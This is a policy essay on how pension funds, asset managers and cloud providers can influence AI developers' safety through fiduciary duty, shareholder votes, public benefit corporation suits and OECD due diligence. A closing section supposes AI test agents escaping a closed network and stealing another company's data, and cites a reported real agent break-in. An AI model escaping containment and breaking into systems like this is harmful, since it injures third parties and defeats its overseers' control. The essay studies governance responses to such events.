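The first reply is that a legislature can regulate both a developer and its owners, as banking law does. A US bank must follow many safety rules, and regulators separately supervise any company that controls it. Laster notes in *Basho* that federal law treats 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares as control, and that regulators can presume control at much lower levels. US securities law sets no minimum holding and defines control as the power to direct a company's management or policies "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A legislature could copy that wording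 to cover cloud providers.

Delaware's legislature set a sharp threshold of one-third so that investors and their lawyers would know in advance whether a deal would expose them to a lawsuit from other shareholders. The threshold was not meant to identify who could prevent an accident with an AI model, so the fact that Amazon falls below it is weak evidence either way about whether Amazon could prevent one.

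The other reply is that the current rules give large investors power without responsibility. Fisch and Solomon (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, point out that Delaware's new definition covers only the power to elect a board, although another recent change to the law lets companies sign contracts that give shareholders much of the board's authority. Bishop and colleagues generally support the new definition, but they accept that the two changes together allow informal control without the liability that usually comes with it. Laster has said he fears that Delaware could become a "haven for shadow controllers".

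Defenders of the present rules can answer that it is common for suppliers to have bargaining power. An airline depends on the companies that make its engines, but few people think those companies should decide whether its pilots are fit to fly. An engine maker is still responsible for its engines, and would be in serious trouble if it knew that an airline was about to fly one in a dangerous condition and kept quiet. FTC staff found that some cloud providers could see how their partners tested models before release. A provider with that access might know enough to warn somebody about a dangerous launch, even if it had no right to stop it.

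## The case for active stewardship by shareholders

Amazon is largely free to decide how much weight to give a developer's safety. Pension fund managers have less freedom, because the law requires them to look after money that belongs to teachers, police officers and other savers. Supporters of active stewardship argue that no new duty is needed, because this one already requires managers to act if a reckless AI developer could damage those savings.

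### What trustees and asset managers owe

In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans. Whoever manages a plan's investments must act solely in the interest of its members, act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters, and diversify the plan's investments. State and city pension funds are exempt from ERISA, but state laws generally hold them to similar standards. Asset managers, the firms that pension funds hire to invest for them, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. A manager that votes its clients' shares must have written policies for voting in the clients' best interest, though it doesn't have to cast every vote.

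In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the benefits ERISA protects are financial, so a trustee can't sacrifice members' returns to make people outside the plan safer. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), it held that trustees must keep monitoring an investment after they buy it. A trustee who learns that an AI developer's conduct threatens the fund's returns therefore has to consider that threat, but it is much less clear what the trustee must then do.

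A trustee can also be sued for doing too much. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas held that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock, which managed much of their retirement money, pursue environmental and social goals with it. He later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss. A trustee who wants to press an AI developer would be wise to write down the financial reasons first.

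State officials disagree about what the duty requires. *Fiduciary Duty Fracas* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) describes a July 2025 letter in which 26 Republican finance officials asked BlackRock, Vanguard and other large managers to stop using index funds for activist voting and to focus only on shareholder value. The officials also objected to managers treating predictions about the distant future as a reason to intervene in companies now. They had climate change in mind, but the objection would apply at least as well to predictions of an AI catastrophe.

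Seventeen officials, mostly from Democratic-led states, replied in *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) that fiduciary duty "calls for active oversight". They argued that pension funds are long-term owners that can't avoid the largest companies and that bear the cost when those companies manage risks badly. BlackRock, which managed $12.5 trillion at the time according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 16 State Financial Officers* (2025), addressed its reply to both these officials and the group they were answering. Neither group's letter is legally binding, but a manager with clients on both sides has a commercial reason to avoid siding strongly with either.

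UK law takes a similar position. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the miners' union wanted the mineworkers' pension scheme to avoid overseas investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge held that trustees must put members' interests first, which normally means their financial interests. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees should take account of any factor that is financially material to a scheme. They may also act on ethical concerns, but only if they have good reason to think members share them and if doing so poses no risk of significant financial harm to the fund.

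Most UK workplace schemes must also publish their policies on financially material risks, voting and engagement. But a particular view of those risks is difficult to enforce in court. In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme* (2023), two members of the main university pension scheme tried to sue the directors of its trustee company, partly over the scheme's fossil fuel investments. The Court of Appeal refused to let the case go ahead.

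Supporters of stewardship are right that existing duties can cover AI safety if the danger is financial. But these duties mostly govern how trustees make decisions. A trustee who took advice about AI risk, considered it honestly and decided to do nothing would probably have met them.

### Stewardship codes

Stewardship codes describe in more detail what a responsible investor does with its shares. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the UK's code, issued a new version that took effect on 1 January 2026. Investors who sign it report on how they monitor companies, engage with them and vote, and on how they respond to risks that affect the whole market, which could easily include AI.

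Signing the UK Stewardship Code is voluntary, but the Financial Conduct Authority requires many asset managers to disclose how far they commit to it or, if they don't, what they do instead. The 2026 version defines stewardship more narrowly than its predecessor, as creating long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries. The 2020 definition also mentioned benefits for the economy, the environment and society. The new wording therefore gives investors less support for pressing an AI developer for the sake of the public.

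The EU's revised Shareholder Rights Directive of 2017 is binding. It requires pension funds, insurers and asset managers to publish an engagement policy, which covers how they monitor a company's strategy, its risks and its social and environmental impact. Each year they must disclose how they carried out the policy. Investors that choose not to do these things must instead publish "a clear and reasoned explanation" of why.

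Lawyers call this approach "comply or explain". A fund manager could publish a statement that it runs low-cost index funds and doesn't engage with individual AI developers because doing so would cost more than it is worth. That might satisfy the directive even if the manager never discussed safety with a developer. The directive covers only shares that trade on regulated markets in the EU, which don't include Nasdaq, so a fund that bought all its Anthropic shares on Nasdaq might not have to explain its lack of engagement with Anthropic.

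### The universal-owner argument

A trustee who must look after members' financial interests needs a financial reason to slow down a profitable company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams gave one in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), which popularised the idea of the universal owner, a large fund with holdings across the economy. On this view, such a fund should care about the value of its whole portfolio, even when that means lower profits at one company.

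Suppose an AI developer is worth $2 trillion and the other companies a fund invests in are worth $100 trillion in total. The fund owns 0.01% of each, so it has $200 million in the developer and $10 billion in the rest. If delaying a risky model would reduce the developer's value by 10%, the delay would cost the fund $20 million. The fund breaks even if the delay also reduces expected losses on its other holdings by $20 million, or 0.2% of their value.

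An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If the model could cause a disaster that wiped out a fifth of the value of the other companies, the delay would break even by making that disaster one percentage point less likely. The fund's size makes no difference, because as long as it owns the same share of everything, the share cancels out:

required reduction = (developer's value × fraction lost) ÷ value of the other companies

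The result depends heavily on the assumptions, however.

| Change to the example | Reduction in expected losses elsewhere needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.2% |
| The developer is worth $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| The delay also costs the other companies 0.1% of their value, because they get useful AI later | 0.3% |
| A rival releases a similar model and cancels half the safety benefit | 0.4%, before counting the rival's release |
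| The fund's share of the developer is a tenth of its share of the other companies | 0.02% |

The third row could easily matter most. The other companies include the developer's chip suppliers and cloud providers, and thousands of businesses that hope to save money with its models. If a delay cost all of them 1%, it would need to prevent expected losses of 1.2%. The fourth row slightly overstates the fund's loss, because a universal owner may also own shares in the rival and so recover some of the developer's lost sales.

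The last row is quite realistic for Anthropic. Index providers commonly give a company less weight when few of its shares are available to trade, and an opinion piece in The Business Times put the shares on offer in its listing at only about 6% of the company. A fund that owns very little of a developer has the best financial reason to want it to be careful, but it has the fewest votes.

In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon argued that large diversified investors could gain from making oil companies cut emissions, even at some cost to those companies, if this protected the rest of the portfolio from climate damage. Jeffrey Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) takes a narrower approach based on portfolio theory. Diversification protects an investor from the failure of one company, but not from a shock that hits all of them together. Gordon thinks managers of broad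 index funds should concentrate on reducing such shocks, because this is one of the few ways they can improve investors' returns relative to risk.

Gordon's version probably suits AI better, because a model that helped someone attack the banking system could hurt almost every company in a portfolio at once. Bad advice from a model to one company's customers might be a serious problem for that company, but it would barely affect a diversified fund.

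### Objections to the universal owner

Roberto Tallarita criticised the theory in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). The paper is about climate change and the largest index fund managers, but most of its objections also apply to AI.

These managers can't influence many of the relevant companies, because they own shares mainly in listed companies and OpenAI hasn't listed yet. They may have even less influence over many of its strongest competitors abroad. If investors slowed down only the developers that answer to them, the portfolio might bear the cost with little gain in safety.

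An asset manager also runs many funds at once. Suppose it has a broad index fund and a technology fund with 20% of its money in the developer. A delay that lowers the developer's value by 10% would lower the technology fund's value by 2%, and the fund's other holdings would have to gain 2.5% to make up for it. The delay could therefore help the broad fund but hurt the technology fund, and the manager owes a duty to the investors in both.

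Tallarita also points out that a portfolio's returns reflect only some of the harm. Many of the people whom climate change will hurt most live in countries where index funds invest little, and the same could be true of a bad AI accident. In the extreme case of human extinction, a fund would lose everything it owns, but it would lose just as much if every company went bankrupt and everyone survived. A trustee who strictly follows financial logic would treat these two outcomes alike, which few savers would want.

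Finally, a company's executives have little reason to care about its shareholders' other investments. They usually hold a lot of the company's stock, and its directors answer to the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, argued that Meta's directors should have considered how its conduct harmed other companies and the wider economy, in which diversified shareholders were also invested. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. He held that directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a portfolio.

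The ruling limits what a universal owner can demand as a legal right, but the fund can still make requests and vote for its own reasons.

The trustees' own duties add a limit separate from Tallarita's argument. Trustees owe these duties to the fund's members, some of whom are already retired. They must be fair to both younger and older members, so a pension fund can look several decades ahead. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 loss in forty years counts for about $14 today, and losses to people who will never belong to the scheme don't count at all. This limit is less of a problem for AI than for climate change, because many forecasts of serious AI risk concern the next decade or so, when most current members will still depend on the fund. It would still exclude most of what people mean by protecting future generations.

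### What pension funds asked for in 2026

New York City's Comptroller, Mark Levine, an elected official who oversees the city's pension funds, put some of this into practice. On 15 October 2026, CNA reported his letter asking Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine cited a call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. According to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*, he also cited press reports that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential" risks to humanity. Levine argued that if the danger was that serious, Anthropic should be as careful about the timing of its listing as about its models.

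The funds had about $330 billion in assets, of which only about $7 million was exposed to Anthropic, through private equity. That would change if Anthropic went public. The city tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, so once the index included Anthropic, the city's funds would "automatically become long-term investors", according to a spokesperson quoted by AFP in Daily Sabah. Levine was asking for changes before the funds acquired shares they hadn't chosen and couldn't easily sell.

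His letter fits the universal-owner argument well. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the funds would lose about $700,000 on their $7 million of exposure. They would break even if the delay protected about 0.0002% of their other assets, assuming all of those assets face the same risk. But Anthropic could ignore him because the funds' exposure was so small. It didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and it listed five weeks later.

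SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, instead asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the listing. On 10 November, it then published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Approaching the bank and the buyers made sense because a company needs both when it raises money and may need neither for years afterwards. But even if the letters deterred some investors, they had no visible effect on the price. Buyers ordered several times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic sold them for more than it had planned.

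Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to Amodei, warning that millions of people with retirement accounts in index funds would soon own Anthropic shares. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* quotes her describing public pensions as "already heavily exposed" to the company. That isn't true of New York City's funds, whose exposure was about 0.002% of assets, though other funds may have had more.

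The worry about index funds crosses party lines. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Montana Republican Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to scrutinise OpenAI's planned listing. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports their concern that state pensions would be "forced buyers" of the shares.

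Pension officials had used similar tactics on SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In May 2026 Levine joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, in objecting to SpaceX's planned governance. Together they managed more than $1 trillion (NYC Comptroller, 2026). In June a coalition of 13 state financial officers asked for stronger shareholder rights and a more independent board (Maryland Comptroller, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*, 2026). SpaceX still listed that month with power concentrated in Elon Musk, so officials managing more than $1 trillion had little more influence than Levine had with $7 million.

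This doesn't show that trustees had a duty to write. Levine is a politician whose policy is to press companies on social issues. In *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), he describes working with state treasurers on climate and human rights. He had also recently asked the software company Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry. Most trustees elsewhere, with similar duties and similar savers, didn't ask Anthropic to wait.

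### How shareholders voted on AI

Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a vote. The board can usually ignore the result legally, but directors may find it embarrassing to ignore a large vote in favor. Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, count about 55 AI proposals in the US and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Both work for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that files some of these proposals.

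"Independent" votes in the table exclude insiders such as founders.

| Company and year | What the proposal concerned | All votes in favour | Independent votes in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | AI misinformation | 21% | | Makinde and Lee |
| Alphabet, 2024 | AI misinformation | | 45.7% | Makinde and Lee |
| Meta, 2024 | AI misinformation | | 53.6% | Makinde and Lee |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | 37.7% | Makinde and Lee |
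| Alphabet, 2025 | Risks from the use of data in AI | 12.4% | | PRI |
| Amazon, 2025 | Climate goals and data centres | 20% | | Makinde and Lee |

The Alphabet data proposal appears in *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports that Alphabet defeated a third AI proposal, on free speech, at the same meeting.

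Shareholders who filed proposals did no better in 2026. Three proposals on Alphabet's ballot concerned AI, covering board oversight, misinformation and the use of data, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*. All ten shareholder proposals at that meeting failed, as did all ten at Meta. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals from its ballot and that none of them went to a vote. SEC staff had mostly stopped reviewing such exclusions that season, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

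Founders' extra votes account for much of this. At Alphabet in 2025, the human rights proposal got 37.7% of independent votes but 14.3% of all votes. Assuming every insider voted against it, independent shareholders cast only about 38% of the votes, so the proposal would have failed even if all of them had supported it. A 2026 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been 96% without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the shares and casts about 61% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage because, KSL reports, their 50.1% also applies to shareholder proposals generally.

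But founders' influence doesn't explain how the largest universal owners voted. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examines 15 AI proposals at US companies up to March 2025. Adjusted for insiders' shares, support for them averaged 30%, almost double the 16% for environmental and social proposals generally. On average, the 15 European asset managers in the sample supported 77% of the AI proposals, and the 20 American managers supported 30%. BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, while Vanguard and State Street supported none.

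These three firms run many of the world's largest index funds, so if diversification alone made investors want to restrain AI companies, their votes should reflect that. They may have judged these particular proposals badly drafted or unnecessary, and they also faced pressure from Republican officials. Even so, their votes are evidence against assuming that universal owners will act on the theory without a rule requiring them to.

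The proposals in the table also have little to do with the decision that matters most for AI safety, which is whether to release a model. They requested reports on misinformation, advertising, data and climate. None called for a company to delay a model, let outsiders test it, or say who could stop its release. A shareholder who voted against a report on targeted advertising might vote differently on a proposal about loss of control.

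The social risks that investors raise are sometimes financially material. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Adopting the shareholders' proposals might not have prevented the harm or the settlement.

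### Three questions for funds to ask

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give funds a more direct approach. They want every investor in frontier AI to ask three questions, both of developers and of companies that use AI in important decisions:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
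- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass if it says so. Funds would publish which companies had answered, then engage with them and vote accordingly.

This is cheap and doesn't ask trustees to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, which they are poorly placed to do. It would also improve on some existing proposals, because it concerns the power to stop a system. The part about voting is weaker, since a fund that voted against Anthropic's management would lose to the founders. Rosenbacke and colleagues also imagine funds refusing to hold a developer that won't answer, but index funds can't easily do that. (Three of the four authors disclose that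 they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.)

Their boldest claim is that funds face legal danger if they do nothing. They describe "fiduciary exposure" as the instrument that can compel funds to act, and argue that a trustee who held a publicly named risk without pricing it won't be able to claim later that no one knew. They cite no statute or case for this.

Ignorance would be a poor excuse, because Anthropic disclosed the risk in its prospectus and *Tibble* requires trustees to monitor what they own. A lawsuit can also change a fund's behaviour without a judgment. In Australia, a young member of the pension fund REST sued it over its handling of climate risk. REST settled in 2020, agreed that climate change was a material financial risk and committed to a target of net zero emissions by 2050.

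But knowledge is only part of a claim, and under ERISA public knowledge can help the trustee. The Supreme Court held in *Dudenhoeffer* that a trustee can generally rely on the market price of a listed share. A claim that the trustee should have seen from public information that the price was too high will therefore usually fail, unless there are special circumstances. If Anthropic disclosed the risk in its prospectus, the trustee can argue that the share price already reflects it.

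The saver would also have to show that the trustee's failure caused a loss. If an AI disaster hurt nearly every company, selling Anthropic shares beforehand would have saved the fund very little. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves write that "across a whole portfolio there is no hedge" against the kind of fast-spreading error they fear. The saver would therefore need to prove that engagement would have prevented the disaster, which would be extremely hard if the fund held only a fraction of a percent of the votes.

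So the threat, at least of damages, is much weaker than they suggest. A trustee who never considered AI risk would have a worse record to defend than one who asked the three questions and kept the answers. That is a sensible reason to ask the questions, but it doesn't create a duty to slow anyone down.

### The right to sue a public benefit corporation

*McRitchie* concerned an ordinary company, but Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of others, which includes considering the harm to others that worries a universal owner.

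Shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, but members of the public can't. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue to enforce its duties as a public benefit corporation, from 2% of its shares to $2 million worth. The Business Times valued the company at $968 billion at the middle of its planned price range, so 2% would have cost about $19 billion. At the listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many pension funds could hold on their own. The 2% threshold still applies at OpenAI, which remains private.

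The threshold is set in shares and doesn't mention votes, so on its face Amazon could bring such a case with its non-voting stock in Anthropic. Some pension funds might not be able to, despite having enough money in the company, because they invest through a pooled fund that owns the shares. New York City's $7 million probably wouldn't have counted for this reason, since it was in private equity holdings.

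A suit over the balancing duty would be difficult to win, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board would have a strong defence if it read the safety tests and heard the objections before releasing the model, and a weaker one if it never looked at the tests. Directors without a conflict of interest would rarely owe damages for getting the balance wrong, so a successful fund would mainly win a court order, perhaps one that makes the board reconsider. Public benefit corporations must report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit, and these reports could help a fund decide whether it has a case.

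Trustees may have a duty to use this right. Trust law treats legal claims as property to look after, and many US states require trustees to take reasonable steps to enforce them. In a 1988 letter to the cosmetics company Avon, the US Department of Labor similarly treated voting as part of managing a pension plan's shares. A right that comes with a share can therefore become part of a trustee's job. But trustees don't have to pursue a claim that would cost more than it is likely to bring in.

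If the delay prevented losses of 0.3% at the other companies, the fund with 0.01% of every company would save $30 million there and lose $20 million on the developer, for a net gain of $10 million. A lawsuit that cost $5 million and had a 10% chance of securing the delay would have an expected benefit of only $1 million, so a prudent trustee would refuse to sue. A fund ten times as large could expect $10 million from the same lawsuit and might reasonably sue. The smaller fund would then benefit without paying, so each fund has a reason to wait for another to sue.

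A legislature could deal with part of this by requiring the largest funds to decide each year whether to engage, vote or sue over an AI developer's safety, and to publish their reasons. Funds could share the cost of a case, since the law lets them combine their shares. But a flat duty to sue would be a mistake, because a trustee would still have to decide whether the board had been too cautious or not cautious enough. Shareholders' financial interests are also part of the balance the board must strike, so an investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious has the same right to sue. Anthropic warned buyers in its draft prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, which would help it defend such a case.

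## The case for due diligence on harms linked to an investment

A pension trustee can act on an AI developer's safety mainly when a failure would cost the fund's members money. International standards of business conduct start instead with the people who might be harmed, whether or not investors also lose money. On this view, a company linked to a harm should try to prevent it, even if it owns only a small stake in the company causing the harm.

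The two most important sets of standards are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The UN principles cover human rights, while the OECD guidelines also cover the environment, bribery, consumers and technology. Under both, companies are expected to carry out due diligence, and how much a company must do depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it.

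### Causing, contributing and being linked

The OECD (2026) applied these ideas to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, with an invented company to illustrate each relation.

| Relation | The OECD's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | A developer trains a model on its users' private data, and the model leaks it | Stop, and repair the harm |
| Contributing | A firm sells a system for monitoring workers to a company with a record of union busting | Stop its own part, repair its share of the harm, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
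| Directly linked | A firm developing a cancer test buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures | Use its leverage to make the supplier prevent or reduce the harm |

Whether a company falls in the second or third row can make a large financial difference, because a company that contributes to a harm should help to repair it, while one that is only linked to the harm should press those who caused it to repair it.

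Contribution must be "substantial", which depends partly on what a company could have foreseen. In a variation on the second example, the firm gives the same monitoring system to a university for a productivity study, and the university secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD says the firm did not substantially facilitate this harm, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave it reason to worry.

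An investor is usually only linked to the harm its investee causes, but it could become a contributor by encouraging that harm, for instance by making its next payment conditional on a launch date that leaves no time for safety tests. Inaction can also make it a contributor. The OECD warns that the cancer-test firm's link may turn into a contribution over time if the firm keeps buying images and takes no steps to help the workers.

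The size of a stake mostly affects an investor's leverage. A fund with 0.01% of a developer has the same kind of responsibility as Amazon with 14.7%, but far fewer ways to act on it. The fund doesn't have to investigate every company it owns at once. It should begin with the harms that are most likely and most severe. Severity includes how many people a harm would affect and whether it could be undone. A small holding in a frontier AI developer could therefore deserve attention before a large holding in a supermarket.

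### Small stakes and the POSCO complaint

Some investors used to deny that these standards applied to them. The main test concerned a $12 billion steel project that the South Korean company POSCO planned in the Indian state of Odisha. In 2012, campaigners from India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway complained about POSCO and two of its minority shareholders, saying that more than 20,000 people would lose their homes or livelihoods because of the project. The shareholders were Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the Dutch pension fund ABP, along with its asset manager, APG.

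Every government that adopts the OECD Guidelines must set up a national contact point, an office that considers complaints that companies haven't followed them. NBIM told the Norwegian contact point that the Guidelines didn't apply to minority shareholders, and refused to cooperate. In May 2013 the contact point found that this refusal breached the Guidelines. It also faulted NBIM for having no strategy for dealing with human rights risks other than child labour at the companies it invested in.

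ABP and APG did cooperate and agreed to use their influence with POSCO. In its final statement of September 2013, the Dutch contact point also concluded that the Guidelines cover minority shareholders.

The UN human rights office had reached the same view of the Guiding Principles that April. The OECD followed with a paper on the financial sector in 2014 and guidance for institutional investors in 2017. Under the 2017 guidance, even a minority shareholding counts as a business relationship. The OECD's 2023 update of its Guidelines lists "investee companies" among the relationships that due diligence should cover.

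So the argument that a stake is too small to require due diligence is weak. That doesn't show that small shareholders can achieve anything. POSCO abandoned the project in 2017, but years of local protest and trouble securing land and iron ore explain the decision better than anything its shareholders did.

### What the OECD asks of investors and cloud providers

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. The first group supplies AI inputs and includes providers of capital, compute and cloud services. The second develops and runs AI systems, and the third uses them. A company can belong to several groups, as Amazon and Google do.

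Due diligence has six steps, which companies should repeat as circumstances change. Most of the practical examples are for developers. Investors have their own list, but cloud providers must work out much of what they should do from advice meant for every company in the chain.

As a first step, senior managers should oversee due diligence on AI, and the board should take responsibility for the company's conduct on AI more broadly. The OECD also suggests setting thresholds that "trigger deeper due diligence". Before buying a stake, an investor could decide which test results would make it reconsider the next payment. A cloud provider could screen developers before accepting them as customers, and evaluate its sales staff partly on responsible conduct, since they might otherwise be rewarded only for selling more computing power.

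Companies should also ask whether their own practices make it harder for their partners to behave well. The OECD's example is a company's purchasing practices, but sales terms can have the same effect. Anthropic's compute commitments, for instance, give it a reason to launch models early. Amazon could reduce this pressure by letting Anthropic defer payments if it paused a model for safety reasons. That would cost Amazon money, but it wouldn't require Amazon to judge whether the model was safe.

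Step two is to find the risks. Input suppliers should identify which of their partners develop AI and get "an initial understanding" of the systems those partners are building. If a developer looks risky, the supplier should ask it directly about:

- the standards it has promised to follow
- the serious risks it has found, and how it decided which to deal with first
- what it is doing about them, by when, and how it checks the results
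- any help it has given to people it has harmed

An investor can include the developer's answers in its analysis of the investment. If the developer won't answer, the OECD suggests using academic studies, safety ratings and reports by campaign groups, while continuing to press for disclosure. A fund with thousands of holdings can also save effort by concentrating on what the OECD calls control points, the few companies through which much of an industry's business passes. The OECD gives chipmakers and foundation models as examples. Large cloud providers also fit the description, though the OECD doesn't list them, so a fund could ask Amazon and Microsoft what checks they carry out on the developers they supply.

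At the third step, a company should act on what it has found by stopping anything it does that contributes to harm and using its leverage over partners that cause harm. It can do this by talking to the partner's managers or board, writing expectations into contracts, linking future orders to good conduct, going to regulators, or warning that the relationship might end. The OECD also mentions restricting services that an AI system needs, including "running servers". This option matters most to cloud providers, because it lets them affect the system directly.

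The separate list for investors includes private talks with the developer, joint work with other investors, public pledges, shareholder resolutions, votes against directors and, if nothing else works, selling the shares. Amazon could use only some of these at Anthropic. Because it has no general vote, it can't oppose directors or, under US rules, file shareholder proposals. It also can't sell its shares for now. Amazon's best options are talks and its supply contract. A pension fund with Class A shares could use most of the list but would have little influence.

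Joint pressure by rivals such as Amazon and Google would carry legal risk under competition law. The OECD tells companies to comply with that law but says responsible conduct initiatives "typically" don't breach it. It recommends asking the authorities in advance, being open about any cooperation, and training staff on the rules. These steps are sensible, but openness alone wouldn't protect rivals that jointly pressed for a delay.

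The fourth step is to check whether these measures worked by assessing the partner periodically. An investor might ask for evidence that a developer had fixed a security problem, and a cloud provider might also be able to see the fix on its own systems. The fifth step is to tell the public what the company found and did, "with due regard for commercial confidentiality". A provider could report that it had suspended a developer's test and explain why, without publishing technical details that would help an attacker.

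The sixth step is to repair harm, which can mean compensation, an apology or changes that prevent a repeat. A financier or provider that contributed to the harm should help repair it, while one that is only linked to the harm should use its leverage to get the developer to repair it.

Due diligence does not make an investor responsible for doing the developer's job. The OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others" and describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not perfection. This partly answers the argument that safety should be left to the developer, because Anthropic would still have to run its own tests and answer for the results.

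The OECD treats its recommendations as separate from legal liability, but after *Vedanta* a cautious lawyer might advise an investor to publish very little about its checks.

### Criticism of the final text

AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from Australia's contact point, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive on managing AI risks. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, worked on the text for two years. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* says the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI.

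The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) similarly objects, in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, that the OECD left companies to decide which risks matter. The OECD chose this approach so that the guidance would "remain evergreen" as understanding of AI changed.

The OECD's examples of high-risk AI uses include help with biological and chemical weapons, but not an AI system that escapes from a test, so an investor could follow all six due diligence steps and never ask about that risk. However, a fixed list of risks would go out of date quickly, and companies might treat anything missing from it as safe. A short list of risks that every investor in a frontier developer must consider, reviewed each year, would address most of the concern about missed risks and leave companies free to add others.

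The Manushya Foundation is harsher, calling it "absurd" to speak of due diligence while leaving out some of the worst harms. It objects in particular to a note that excludes the supply chains behind AI hardware, including mining. The OECD covers these supply chains in separate guidance, so they aren't exempt. But an investor tracing the harm behind one AI model from the mine to the data centre would have to combine several documents on its own.

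### When test agents break into another company

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can find security flaws. The agents are meant to stay inside a closed network, but they get out, break into a software company and copy its customers' data, similar to how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A cloud provider hosts the test and owns 14% of the developer in non-voting shares.

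The provider should first stop the attack. It can cut off the machines running the test, keep the records that show what happened, and make sure the software company knows. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend a customer whose activity threatens other people's systems, though a large developer may have negotiated different terms. The provider has no reason at this stage to interrupt service to the hospitals and businesses that use the developer's finished models, unless those models are part of the attack.

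Next, it should work out how it was involved. If it simply rented out computers and had no reason to expect trouble, it is probably only linked to the harm. It looks more like a contributor if it helped to design the closed network badly, or agreed to remove a safeguard while knowing what the test was for. An earlier escape would matter too, because a provider that had seen one would find it harder to say that the second was unforeseeable. (The shares make little difference here, but they could if the provider had used its position as an investor to hurry the test along.)

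Then the provider should ask the developer for a written plan with dates. The developer might agree to pause such tests until an outside specialist has tried and failed to escape from the network, and to compensate the software company within three months. The provider competes with the developer, so it shouldn't necessarily receive every technical detail. The OECD suggests confidentiality agreements or disclosure to a trusted outside body, and either would let someone check the plan without giving the developer's methods to a rival.

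The OECD doesn't say exactly when a provider should reduce its support. It treats ending a relationship as a last resort, for cases in which attempts to reduce the harm have failed or have no realistic chance, or the harm is too severe to continue. A provider could turn this into a set of steps and write them into its contract before anything goes wrong:

| What the developer does | What the provider could do |
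|---|---|
| Stops the agents, tells the victim and agrees to a plan | Keep this kind of test suspended until the outside specialist approves the network, and continue other services |
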